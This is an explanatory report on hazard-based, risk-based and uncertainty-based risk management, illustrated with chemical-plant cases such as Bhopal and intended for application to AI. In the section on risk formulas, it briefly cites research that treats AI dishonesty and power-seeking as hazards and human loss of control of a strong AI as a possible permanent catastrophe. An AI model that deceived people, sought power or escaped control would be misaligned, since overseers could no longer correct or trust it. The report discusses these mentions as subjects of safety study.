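# Hazard-based and uncertainty-based approaches to managing risk from new technologies, and their application to AI

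## What do hazard, risk and uncertainty mean, and what does each approach act on?

Risk management means finding out how an activity or technology could cause harm and deciding what to do about it. Engineers developed much of the practice for chemical plants, nuclear reactors and machinery. Researchers and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to general-purpose AI models. These models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of tasks, including some their developers did not foresee.

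There are three broad approaches to managing risk from new technologies. A hazard-based approach removes or reduces whatever can cause harm, without waiting for an estimate of how likely the harm is. Risk-by-risk management, which regulators usually call "risk-based", starts with a list of what might go wrong. The manager estimates how likely and how bad each item is, then treats each one until the remaining risk is acceptable. An uncertainty-based approach starts with what is unknown, and uses further research, safety margins, reversible steps and preparation for surprises. Distinguishing these approaches requires a few terms that people tend to use interchangeably in everyday speech.

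### The basic terms

A hazard is a potential source of harm. This definition comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for people who draft safety standards. A tank of toxic gas and a pathogen in a laboratory freezer are both hazards. *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) also includes information, such as messages that spread panic. An AI model's ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack fits the definition too.

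A hazard is a source of danger, and it exists whether or not anyone gets hurt. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the ocean as an example. Crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk, while crossing it on the liner Queen Elizabeth carries a small one. The liner is a safeguard that reduces the risk without changing the hazard.

Exposure is the contact of people, or things they value, with a hazard. Vulnerability is how badly that contact would harm them. For natural disasters, PreventionWeb (2015) uses "exposure" to mean the location of people, housing and production in hazard-prone areas, and "vulnerability" to mean their susceptibility to damage and loss. A house on stilts is as exposed to flooding as an ordinary house on the same flood plain, but it is less vulnerable.

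Uncertainty is lack of knowledge about which outcomes are possible, how likely they are, or how bad they would be. ISO (2022), in its vocabulary of risk management, calls it "the root source of risk", but risk also requires a possible loss. Kaplan and Garrick imagine an heir waiting for auditors to settle whether an inheritance comes to $1 million or $2 million. The heir is uncertain but faces no risk, because neither outcome is a loss. If everyone knows that a harm is coming and how large it will be, the harm is a known loss rather than a risk. *Safety of New Nuclear Reactors*, a set of lecture slides by Kudinov, states that risk requires both potential damage and uncertainty.

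Writers disagree about how much risk depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick recall a man in Los Angeles who did not know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching inside was perfectly safe, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was very risky. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk is always relative to an observer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a person who does not know whether a grass snake is poisonous. That person is uncertain, but because the species is not poisonous, there is no risk in ordinary speech. On either view, finding out is useful. Kaplan and Garrick even count awareness as a safeguard, because a hole in the road around the corner is less of a risk to a driver who knows about it.

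### Two formulas, and what they leave out

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, combine these terms in an equation familiar from disaster studies:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

They call the equation notional. "Hazard" means the severity and prevalence of the source of danger, and the multiplication sign means only that the factors interact. The equation is useful mainly for showing where to intervene. The owner of a chemical plant can switch to less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build far from towns (exposure) or give workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Hendrycks and Mazeika sort AI safety research the same way. Work on making AI systems less prone to dishonesty or power-seeking reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and work on withstanding attacks and unusual situations reduces vulnerability.

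The equation has no term for how likely the hazard is to occur, so Hendrycks and Mazeika afterwards weight each hazard by its probability. It has no term for recovery either. *Disaster risk information* (2017), a definition from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists capacity alongside the other three factors, and Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a longer version of the equation that divides by "ability to cope". They reason that if people lost control of a strong AI system, that ability might be zero, and the risk of a permanent catastrophe would then be limitless. But the equation's signs don't stand for actual arithmetic, so calling the risk limitless only restates the premise that nobody could recover.

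Aven and colleagues give a version that an analyst can actually compute: the probability that the hazard occurs, times the probability that it then reaches the people or things in question, times the damage to expect if it does. Engineers often shorten this further:

Risk = Likelihood × Severity

If severity is measured in deaths, the product is the expected number of deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this sense of "risk" entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an influential assessment of American nuclear power plants, and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. The two numbers still include the effects of exposure and vulnerability, but a reader can no longer see them separately.

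Multiplying probability by consequence also hides the difference between frequent small accidents and rare enormous ones. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 of killing one person and a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000,000 of killing 10,000 both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year, but few towns would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick call "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason. Aven and colleagues add that expected values can be informative for large populations but not in general. One of the fuller descriptions of risk in their glossary also includes the knowledge behind the numbers and how strong it is, which distinguishes a failure rate drawn from thirty years of valve records from an identical figure that somebody guessed.

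Kaplan and Garrick preferred to define risk as a table in which each line gives a scenario, its probability and its consequence. They defined hazard as the same table without the probability column. They also responded to a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, that any list of scenarios is finite and can leave out the ones nobody has thought of. They agreed, and added a last line for "other" scenarios. The analyst must estimate the probability of this line too, partly from the evidence that no such scenario has happened yet, which is weak evidence for a technology with a short record.

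The three approaches act on different parts of the table. Removing a hazard reduces the consequences on every line at once, including the last, marked "other". Risk-by-risk management lowers the probability or the consequences on individual lines. An uncertainty-based approach deals with the "other" line and with how much to trust the numbers above it.

### Two standard definitions of risk

ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad. Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of how probable harm is and how severe it would be. Harm means injury to people or damage to their health, property or the environment. Guide 51 counts exposure as part of the probability.

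For a chemical company planning a new plant, an unpredictable gas price is a risk under ISO 31000, whether the price rises or falls, but not under Guide 51. A leak that might kill the neighbours is a risk under both, but the two differ on what counts as dealing with it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that "risk treatment" in ISO 31000 includes transferring a risk to someone else or accepting it, neither of which reduces harm. For example, insurance would protect the company's finances but not the neighbours. They borrow the stages of their process from ISO 31000 but give Guide 51 priority on content, because they regard the most capable general-purpose AI as a field where protecting human life comes first.

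The broader definition has the advantage of putting uncertainty at the centre, whereas a probability paired with a severity can look like settled knowledge. The textbook chapter *Hazard, risk, and uncertainty* criticises such pairings for describing how to measure risk without explaining what it is, and for implying that the two numbers are certain, which they rarely are. The weakness of ISO 31000 is that people outside the organisation matter only so far as the organisation's "objectives" take account of them, although ISO's vocabulary adds that objectives relate to the needs of all relevant interested parties.

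Neither definition is about to replace the other. ISO 45001, a standard on health and safety at work, contains a version of each. The standards bodies confirmed Guide 51 in July 2025, and ISO has a third edition of ISO 31000 in draft. Economists who follow Frank Knight instead use "risk" when the odds are known and "uncertainty" when they are not. Aven and colleagues' committee set out to write an authoritative glossary, but began from the view that one agreed set of definitions is unrealistic. In this report, "risk" means harm that may or may not occur, which is closer to Guide 51's definition.

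### One tank of gas, three ways to make it safer

Suppose a plant stores 40 tonnes of toxic gas (all figures in this example are invented). Its engineers have listed three failures that could release the gas, with yearly frequencies of 10, 5 and 2 in 100,000. Each would kill 100 people. The frequencies add up to 17 in 100,000, and multiplying by 100 deaths gives 0.017 expected deaths a year.

An engineer who addresses one risk at a time starts with the most frequent failure and fits a device that prevents 90% of its occurrences. This reduces the failure's frequency to 1 in 100,000 and total expected deaths to 0.008 a year.

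A hazard-based engineer asks why the plant needs 40 tonnes, and finds a way to run it on 2. If deaths are proportional to stock, each failure now kills 5 people instead of 100, and the total is 0.00085, even though failures are just as frequent. That proportionality is an assumption, and it might not hold for a real gas cloud. Smaller stocks may also mean more frequent deliveries, each of which could cause a spill, and Guide 51 warns against measures that reduce one risk by creating another intolerable one.

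An uncertainty-based engineer doubts that the list of possible failures is complete. She puts distance between the tank and the nearest houses and draws up an evacuation plan, since both protect people whichever failure occurs. She may also pay for valve tests to learn whether the listed frequencies are right. In this example, the evacuation plan alone halves the deaths from any release.

Now add a fourth failure that nobody listed, with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and the same 100 deaths at full stock.

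| Measure | Expected deaths a year, listed failures only | With the unlisted failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | 0.027 |
| Device on the first failure | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Stock cut to 2 tonnes | 0.00085 | 0.00135 |
| Evacuation plan | 0.0085 | 0.0135 |
| All three together | 0.0002 | 0.00045 |

The device removes 53% of the expected deaths if we count only the failures on the engineers' list, but 33% if we include the fourth failure. The smaller stock removes 95% and the evacuation plan 50% in both columns, because neither depends on knowing what will release the gas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same reason for preferring to replace a flammable material rather than guard it, because an unforeseen chain of events can still start a fire while the material is there.

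Safety devices can sometimes do better than removing the hazard, as other invented figures show. If devices stopped 99% of all three listed failures, the listed total would fall to 0.00017, a fifth of the figure for the smaller stock. With the unlisted failure included, however, the same plant's total would be 0.01017, more than seven times the figure for the smaller stock. The choice therefore depends largely on how much of the danger is on the list, and no real engineer could fill in the right-hand column of the table, which includes the unlisted failure.

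The plant can use more than one approach, as the last row shows. Guide 51 also combines them. It tells designers to identify each hazard and reduce its risk until it is tolerable, giving inherently safe design priority over guards, and guards priority over warnings. Engineers call this kind of ordering a hierarchy of controls. The categories also overlap. Keeping a smaller stock is a hazard-based measure, but it is valuable partly because it protects against the unknown.

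### What other people mean by "hazard-based"

The labels are not used consistently. System safety engineers also use "hazard-based" to describe listing a system's hazards and controlling each one, much as in the Guide 51 procedure. By the definitions above, that is mostly risk-by-risk management, since the hazard often remains in place behind a guard.

Chemicals regulators use "hazard-based" in another sense. They mean acting on a substance's intrinsic properties, such as its ability to cause cancer, without estimating how much of it reaches anyone. Lofstedt, in *Risk versus hazard*, a talk on European regulation, describes a lively debate over whether to base rules on these properties or on an assessment of likelihood and severity. He found Britain inclined towards risk, and Denmark and Sweden much more towards hazard. He also notes that the two are not mutually exclusive, because assessing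 a risk requires first understanding the hazard. The distinction between the two words in Dutch, French, German and Swedish differs from the English one, and IEC (2013) records that the French "risque" can mean either.

Lofstedt's main case is bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics. In September 2010 the European Food Safety Authority reviewed new studies and found no convincing reason to change its tolerable daily intake of 0.05 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Two months later the European Commission decided to ban BPA from baby bottles. Lofstedt classes the ban as hazard assessment. But when Commissioner Dalli announced it, he spoke of "areas of uncertainty" in the new studies. That is an argument for precaution, which means acting against a possible serious harm before anyone has established how likely it is.

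## How does uncertainty create the opportunity for risk?

If the operators of a chemical plant knew that a valve would fail on Tuesday, they would replace it on Monday. Many accidents happen because nobody has such knowledge. The gas behind the valve causes the harm, but uncertainty keeps people from avoiding it. This is why Kudinov's slides treat both uncertainty and potential damage as conditions of risk. *Expanding the Uncertainty Toolkit for Risk Analysis* (Keese, 2025) also treats uncertainty as a condition of risk, and adds that most international standards for risk analysis give little guidance on it.

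### Less uncertainty does not always mean less harm

If risk means harm that may or may not occur, then by definition there is no risk without uncertainty. But removing uncertainty doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Kudinov's slides also quote an estimate that fine particles from burning fossil fuels cause 10.2 million early deaths a year. Nobody can predict which people will die this way next year, so each person faces a risk. For the world as a whole, a very large number of deaths is close to certain, and being predictable doesn't make them any less bad.

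*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) calls reducing uncertainty an epistemic goal, or a goal about what people know, rather than a practical one. Knowing more is useful because it allows better choices. In an invented example, suppose one of two tanks is corroded and will burst next year, killing ten people, and the owner can afford to replace only one. If the owner picks at random, the expected number of deaths is five. An inspection that finds the corroded tank reduces this to zero, provided the owner then replaces it. If the owner can't afford to replace either tank and can't move people away, ten people die whatever the inspection finds.

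Hansson also suggests that, when choosing between technologies, picking the one with fewer unknowns keeps the possible danger within narrower limits. This is sensible if the options look about equally harmful, but a well-understood option, such as burning coal, can still be worse than a newer one that people know far less about.

### Dice, commutes and coconuts

The economist Frank Knight distinguished three kinds of uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). *Risk and uncertainty in the digital ecosystem* (Van den Berg, 2026) explains them with everyday examples.

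Anyone can work out the odds for a fair die before the first throw, because its six outcomes are equally likely. Knight called this a priori probability. A commuter who wants to know how long the subway takes has to keep a record of past trips. After some months the record gives a good approximation, but it is useful only while the subway keeps running as it did. This is statistical probability. Some events are so unlike any others that nobody can group them with similar cases and count how often they happen. Van den Berg borrows the example of a man who plans carefully for everything that might go wrong on a tropical holiday, and dies when a coconut falls on his head. Knight called judgements about such events "estimates", and later writers call the condition Knightian uncertainty. Knight thought it covered most business decisions.

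Van den Berg objects that people use "risk" for dice, storms and terrorist attacks alike, and so expect the odds of a storm or an attack to be as exact as those of a dice roll. Hansson makes a similar point about engineering. Strictly speaking, the odds are known only for idealised devices such as dice and roulette wheels, so engineers who treat the odds in a real decision as known have chosen to simplify it.

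In place of sharp categories, van den Berg proposes a scale that runs from events people can calculate exactly, on the left, to events they cannot predict at all, on the right. Four factors determine where an event falls:

- **Complexity.** The more variables and connections to other systems an event involves, the further right it goes.
- **Data.** Plentiful, good records move it to the left, as long as the future resembles the past.
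- **Simulation.** Events that people can model well also belong on the left, because they can try out a disaster without hurting anyone.
- **Human intention.** Events that depend on what people decide to do go to the right.

Airliner safety involves relatively little uncertainty. The number of variables that matter is limited, a public database of incidents goes back to 1919, and pilots train in simulators. Terrorism involves much more uncertainty because there are too many possible targets and methods, and attackers look for whatever the defenders have not considered. Boulders outside a building stop a truck, but an attacker who sees them can choose another method or another building. Van den Berg finds many of the same difficulties in cybersecurity, where new code arrives daily and an attacker needs only one weakness, and recommends adding preparedness and security by design to ordinary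 risk management.

The scale is helpful, but van den Berg is probably too pessimistic about its right-hand end. The article places earthquakes there and concludes that risk management does little to reduce their impact. Yet it also mentions that engineers test designs for large buildings against simulated earthquakes. Nobody can predict when the next earthquake will come, but engineers can predict fairly well how the shaking will affect a large building.

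### Why no list of risks is complete

Risk-by-risk management depends on a list of risks, and Kaplan and Garrick agreed with an imagined critic that any such list is incomplete. They rejected this as a reason to stop building nuclear reactors, because any alternative would also need a risk analysis, and that analysis would be incomplete too.

This reply works best when the alternatives are about equally familiar. If one option has a century of records and the other is new, both lists have gaps, but the new technology's are likely to be larger.

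To put a probability on their "other" category, Kaplan and Garrick proposed Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence here is that nothing in the category has happened yet, and an analyst can learn very little from that when a technology is new. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that unlisted accidents happen at a plant once in 1,000 years or once in 10,000. A hundred plants then run for ten years without one. The chance of such a clean record is 37% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower, so the analyst should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 71%. If the technology is new and only one plant has run for ten years, the probability rises only to 50.2%.

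The evidence is also flawed because, as Kaplan and Garrick note, analysts would have added any unlisted scenario to the list once it happened. The "other" category therefore never contains past accidents, even if earlier lists repeatedly missed them. Counting how many past accidents were missing from the list when they happened would be more informative.

Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, still considered incompleteness the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis, but he blamed practice more than principle. He argued that analysts know how to make more complete assessments but often don't because regulations do not require them. His example was Unit 1 of the Fukushima nuclear plant, which lost a means of removing heat in the 2011 disaster because people did not fully understand how its valves would behave under degraded conditions. Better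 analysis might have identified that problem. The criticism is strongest for scenarios that analysts could not have identified however diligent they were.

Even analysts who remember to include an "other" category tend to make it too small. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) illustrates a known bias with estimates of the chance of being late tomorrow. People give a lower figure for "late for any reason" than they get by adding up their own figures for oversleeping, traffic and meeting a friend on the way. An "other" category likewise groups many possibilities under one estimate, and the analyst cannot name them.

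### The case against expected values

Aven and Derbyshire belong to a school of risk research that calls its view the "uncertainty-based perspective". This perspective mainly concerns how analysts should understand and describe risk, though it also supports managing what is not known. In *On how to define, understand and describe risk*, Aven (2010) proposed replacing probability with uncertainty in the definition of risk, because analysts who go straight to probabilities can easily overlook what they do not know. *An uncertainty‐based risk perspective on risk perception and communication* (Aven, 2025) again describes risk as consequences, their severity and uncertainty. In a recording from the University of Stavanger (2025), Aven says that ordinary people sometimes disagree with experts because they consider uncertainties that the experts leave out.

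The criticism is aimed mainly at the expected value, such as the expected number of deaths. As Derbyshire summarises it, Aven's argument is that people care about how many will actually die in a pandemic. The expected value is an average over an endless series of similar pandemics, and analysts can be much surer of that average than of what will happen this time. Suppose a disease has a 1% chance of killing a million people and a 99% chance of killing nobody. The expected number of deaths is 10,000. An analyst could know this figure exactly and also know that the actual number will not be 10,000.

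Defenders of expected values can answer that they use the average to compare options, not to forecast outcomes. Decision theorists such as Leonard Savage justified a version of this approach, expected utility, even for choices that people make only once. Derbyshire responds that Savage's theory treats unknown outcomes as negligible, and that in many real decisions they are not.

Derbyshire's main example is the British government's response to COVID-19 in early 2020. The government first modelled how the virus would spread, using estimates of transmission that turned out too low, and delayed a strict quarantine by two weeks. According to one estimate that Derbyshire cites, acting a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. The delay also removed the option of containing the virus with little harm, because it had by then spread widely. This is a good example of an irreversible choice made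 on poor data, but it is weaker evidence against expected values themselves, because the models had the wrong inputs. An analyst who gave fast spread a reasonable probability, and counted the deaths it would cause, could have used an expected value to argue for acting at once.

Derbyshire's argument is stronger on how people respond to a measure. Research can uncover facts that nobody has discovered yet, but some possibilities do not exist until someone reacts. When a central bank restricts one kind of lending, financial firms look for a way around the rule, and the danger moves elsewhere in the financial system. Hansson gives the simpler example of drivers with better brakes, who have tended to drive faster or brake later. An engineer could test the brakes for years without learning this, because drivers change their behaviour only once they have the new brakes.

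### Potential surprise

Derbyshire's alternative to probability comes from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who developed it from the late 1940s onward. Shackle suggested asking how surprised one would be if an outcome occurred, given how the world looks now. On a scale from 0 to 10, 0 means the outcome seems perfectly possible and 10 means it seems impossible.

To choose between options, the decision-maker imagines the outcomes of each and gives them surprise scores, then picks out the gain and the loss for each option that stand out most because they are large and believable. In one of Derbyshire's examples, these are a loss of $10,000 with a score of about 3 and a gain of $25,000 with a score of about 4. The decision-maker compares the options using these pairs rather than averages.

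The probabilities of rival outcomes must add up to 100%, so if someone thinks of a new outcome, its probability has to come from the others. If the "other" category is too small to cover it, the probability of a serious danger already on the list may fall, although nothing about that danger has changed. Surprise scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so several rival outcomes can all score 0, and a new one can be added without changing the other scores.

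This problem is smaller for industrial accidents than Derbyshire suggests. In the earlier gas tank example, adding a fourth type of failure did not change the frequencies of the first three, because the fourth's probability came from the chance that nothing would go wrong. The problem is more serious when the listed outcomes already account for nearly all the probability, as with the possible results of a war.

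Potential surprise also has difficulties. The scale is entirely subjective, so one person may score an outcome 3 and another 6, and no record of past events can show who was right. Nor does it help much with the "other" category. Hardly anyone would be astonished if a new technology had some unforeseen effect, so the category would score close to 0 for almost every new technology and wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

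Derbyshire sees potential surprise mainly as a way to make people think about extremes, not as a replacement for risk analysis. *Adapting scenario planning to create an expectation for surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental support for this use. It reports a randomised trial of scenario planning, a method in which groups work out several different futures in detail. Participants asked for surprising values gave more extreme answers than those asked for values that were extreme "yet still probable". The result does not show whether the more extreme answers were better guides to the future.

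### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A list can be complete and its probabilities still wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the chance of an accident only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full chance is:

P(accident) = P(accident if the analysis is sound) × P(sound) + P(accident if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

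Suppose an analysis estimates the chance of an accident at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, and if it is, the chance of an accident is 1%. The chance that the analysis is sound and an accident happens is 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 1 in a million. The chance that the analysis is flawed and an accident happens is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The total chance of an accident is therefore about 1 in 10,000, about a hundred times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed.

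The same assumptions make little difference to larger risks:

| Calculated chance | Total chance, allowing for a flawed analysis | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 5,000 | 2 times |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times |

The last two rows matter to anyone deciding where to spend money on safety. A new safeguard that lowers the calculated chance from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion reduces the total chance by only about 1% if it does nothing in the cases where the analysis is wrong. Checking the analysis well enough to halve the chance of a flaw reduces the total by almost half. A second argument for safety reduces it even more if the two arguments are independent. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total falls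 to about 2 in a million.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Retractions also miss many errors. There can be mistakes in the arithmetic, the model or the underlying theory. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

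It is much harder to estimate how likely the accident is if the analysis is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that for particle colliders "we really have very little idea" what this probability should be. One of their examples shows that a flawed argument for safety does not make a technology dangerous. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists had calculated that the yearly chance of its producing a planet-destroying form of matter was below 2 in a billion. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but only people on surviving planets could observe this. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, the estimate was even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion.

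Critics have objected that an error could just as well make the true risk lower than the calculated one. Ord and colleagues agree that this holds for moderate probabilities. But when a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, the true figure can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example from the Large Hadron Collider. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance of disaster below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>, which would require far more confidence than anyone has in a physical theory or a long chain of calculations.

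The formula is also easy to abuse, since anyone can get an alarming total by choosing a large enough number for the unknown part. Ord and colleagues deny that their method would forbid people to drop a pencil in case it somehow destroyed the world. They argue that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. So people need at least some account of how the harm could happen before they take an unknown danger seriously.

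### Can a probability express every uncertainty?

The error calculation seems to undermine the case against probability, because it expresses ignorance as a number. Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, say that this is always possible. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, writing that when people lack data, there is nothing else to do *but* use probability. They explained what the numbers mean by imagining a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A person assigns a probability of 0.632 to a reactor running safely if they are as confident of that as they are that a random coupon will be numbered 632 or less. Kaplan and Garrick could also show how well founded an accident frequency was by giving it a range of likely values, which is narrow if the figure rests on good data and wide if it is a guess.

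People often have to make decisions using uncertain probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, accepts that probabilities for AI catastrophes are imprecise and contested, and that they have to come from experts' qualitative judgements. It argues that people must use them anyway when they cannot avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a choice.

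Derbyshire replies with the example of a woman drawing balls from an urn. She believes that it contains only red and black balls, and uses Bayes' theorem to estimate the proportion of red ones. Then she draws a yellow ball. She had given yellow a probability of zero, which Bayes' theorem can never raise, so she has to start again with a new list of colours.

A careful Bayesian would have kept some probability for "another colour", and the calculation would still work when the yellow ball appeared. Derbyshire mentions the statistician Dennis Lindley's rule that nothing should be given a probability of exactly 0 or 1 unless logic settles it. Derbyshire also accepts that an analyst may be able to put a probability on any single event, however unusual, but objects that doing so keeps attention on what people already know.

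The Bayesians are right that an analyst can always assign a probability to "another colour", but that number is only as good as the analyst's reasons for it, and it does not show which colour will appear or what should happen next. Hansson adds that a calculation cannot accurately correct for the possibility that it is wrong, which is one reason engineers build in extra strength as well as calculating. A plant manager who assigns a probability of 2% to "other accidents" knows that it may be worth spending something to guard against them, but not whether to buy a stronger tank, a better alarm or a second road out of town.

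## When is it better to remove a hazard than to control it?

A plant manager who cannot predict the next accident can still limit the damage by keeping a smaller amount of dangerous material on site. Chemical engineers have made this a design method, and regulators do something similar when they ban a substance instead of limiting how people use it. But removing a hazard may also take away something useful, and whatever replaces it may turn out to be dangerous too.

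### Inherently safer design

In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. Only a small part of it reacted on each pass, so the plant had to send the rest through again. Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, calls these repeat trips "free rides". They meant that plants of this type held large stocks of hot, pressurised liquid that turned to vapour and spray if it leaked.

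In a 1977 lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak", Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, proposed designing chemical plants to avoid hazards. Engineers at the time usually looked for the hazards in a design and then added equipment to control them. Engineers now call Kletz's approach inherently safer design. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a study of an American pesticide plant, lists four ways to do it: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

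Minimising means using as little of the hazardous material as possible. Kletz suggests replacing a large reactor vessel with a long, thin tube. In theory, a tube 5 centimetres wide could carry 20,000 tonnes a year. If the tube broke, its narrowness would limit the leak, and an operator could stop the flow by closing a valve.

Substitution means using a safer material or reaction. For example, one way to purify helium is to pass it over very cold carbon, but if the helium contains too much oxygen, the carbon absorbs the oxygen and can explode. Silica gel is a safer substitute because it cannot burn, although it purifies helium less efficiently.

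Moderating a hazard means using the material in a less dangerous form or under milder conditions, for example by diluting or refrigerating it. The National Research Council also counts building the plant far from people as moderation, though distance reduces exposure rather than the hazard itself.

Simplifying means removing complications that give people and machines more chances to fail. At one plant, two workers had to operate a pair of valves on different floors and could misunderstand each other. Moving one valve close to the other removed that risk.

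Engineers say "inherently safer" rather than "inherently safe", and they mean safer with respect to a particular hazard. A less toxic solvent may still catch fire. Kletz accepted that his own examples had this limitation. For example, curing a coating with ultraviolet light avoids flammable and toxic solvents, but the light can injure people.

### Bhopal

The standard example used to argue for removing a hazard is the disaster at Bhopal, India, in December 1984. A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide made pesticides there from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic liquid that evaporates easily and gives off heat when it reacts with water. MIC was an intermediate, meaning the plant made it in one step and used it up in a later one. The plant stored it in tanks between those steps.

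On the night of 2 December, water got into one of the tanks. The National Research Council describes how the safeguards failed. The plant had moved elsewhere the refrigeration equipment that should have slowed the reaction. The scrubber, which should have neutralised at least some of the vapour, was not running, and the flare tower, which should have burned it, was out of service because of corroded pipes. The last defence, a curtain of water, was too small for a release of this size. More than 40 tons of MIC escaped into the surrounding neighbourhoods while many people were asleep.

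The gas killed close to 3,800 people almost at once, according to the reports that the National Research Council cites. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* gives estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades.

Several safeguards in a row are much less reliable if they tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose each of four safeguards is out of action a tenth of the time. If they fail independently, all four will be out of action at once only 1 time in 10,000. But if they usually fail for the same reason, such as a company cutting back on maintenance, the figure could be close to 1 in 10. Bhopal was more like the second case. The plant was short of staff, maintained its equipment badly and had not acted on concerns that inspectors raised.

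The plant also had no need to store so much MIC. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* points out that it could have used the MIC as it was made, and the worst possible leak would then have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. According to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, large German and Japanese chemical companies already refused to store MIC in large tanks. An article from the National Society of Professional Engineers describes a plant in the United States that had been bringing in MIC by rail from 1,200 miles away. Within six months of the disaster, it had a new process that made MIC on site and used it immediately, so the plant never held more than a few pounds.

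Better management might also have prevented the disaster, or at least made it much smaller. The National Research Council calls the plant's management failures a root cause. But a plant with a large tank of MIC needs good management every day the tank is full, whereas a plant with a few pounds of it can be managed badly for a year without killing thousands of people.

Even so, a hazard can come back. If a design is safe because it keeps only a small stock of a dangerous material, a later decision to store more makes it unsafe. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* recounts that the plant originally had approval only to mix pesticides from ingredients, including fairly small amounts of imported MIC, but that competition then led the company to make the ingredients itself.

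### The hierarchy of controls

People who work in occupational safety have a more general version of Kletz's preference, called the hierarchy of controls. The best-known hierarchy, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, has five levels. The table applies them to a hypothetical workshop that cleans metal parts in an open bath of toxic solvent.

| Level | What the workshop could do | What has to keep working |
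|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Change the process so that the parts do not need cleaning | Nothing, unless someone brings the solvent back |
| Substitution | Clean the parts with water and detergent | Nothing, if the new cleaner has no serious hazard of its own |
| Engineering controls | Enclose the bath and extract the vapour | Seals, fans and filters |
| Administrative controls | Train workers, post warnings and limit time near the bath | Attention, memory and supervision |
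| Personal protective equipment | Provide respirators and gloves | The right equipment, a good fit, and every worker wearing it every time |

Elimination comes first because it prevents every accident involving the solvent, including accidents nobody has thought of. Substitution also removes the old hazard but may introduce a new one.

Engineering controls leave the solvent in place and put something between it and the workers. Chemical engineers divide these controls into passive and active ones. A wall around a storage tank is passive, because it holds back a spill just by being there. A sprinkler is active, because something has to turn it on. Passive protection is usually more reliable, but the hazard is still there if the protection fails. Kletz points out that fire insulation can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Using a material that does not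 burn avoids this problem because it needs no insulation.

The two lowest levels depend on what people do. *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool* (Johnson, 2024) ranks warnings, procedures and protective equipment lowest for effectiveness and reliability. *Hierarchy of Hazard Controls* (2026), in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, explains that workers tend to find ways around procedures that are complicated or make production quotas harder to meet. Protective equipment is the last barrier, so if a respirator leaks, the worker is exposed to the vapour.

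Removing most of a hazard also limits the worst case, as the smaller stock did in the earlier gas tank example. This helps emergency planners, because they have fewer schools, hospitals and prisons to evacuate.

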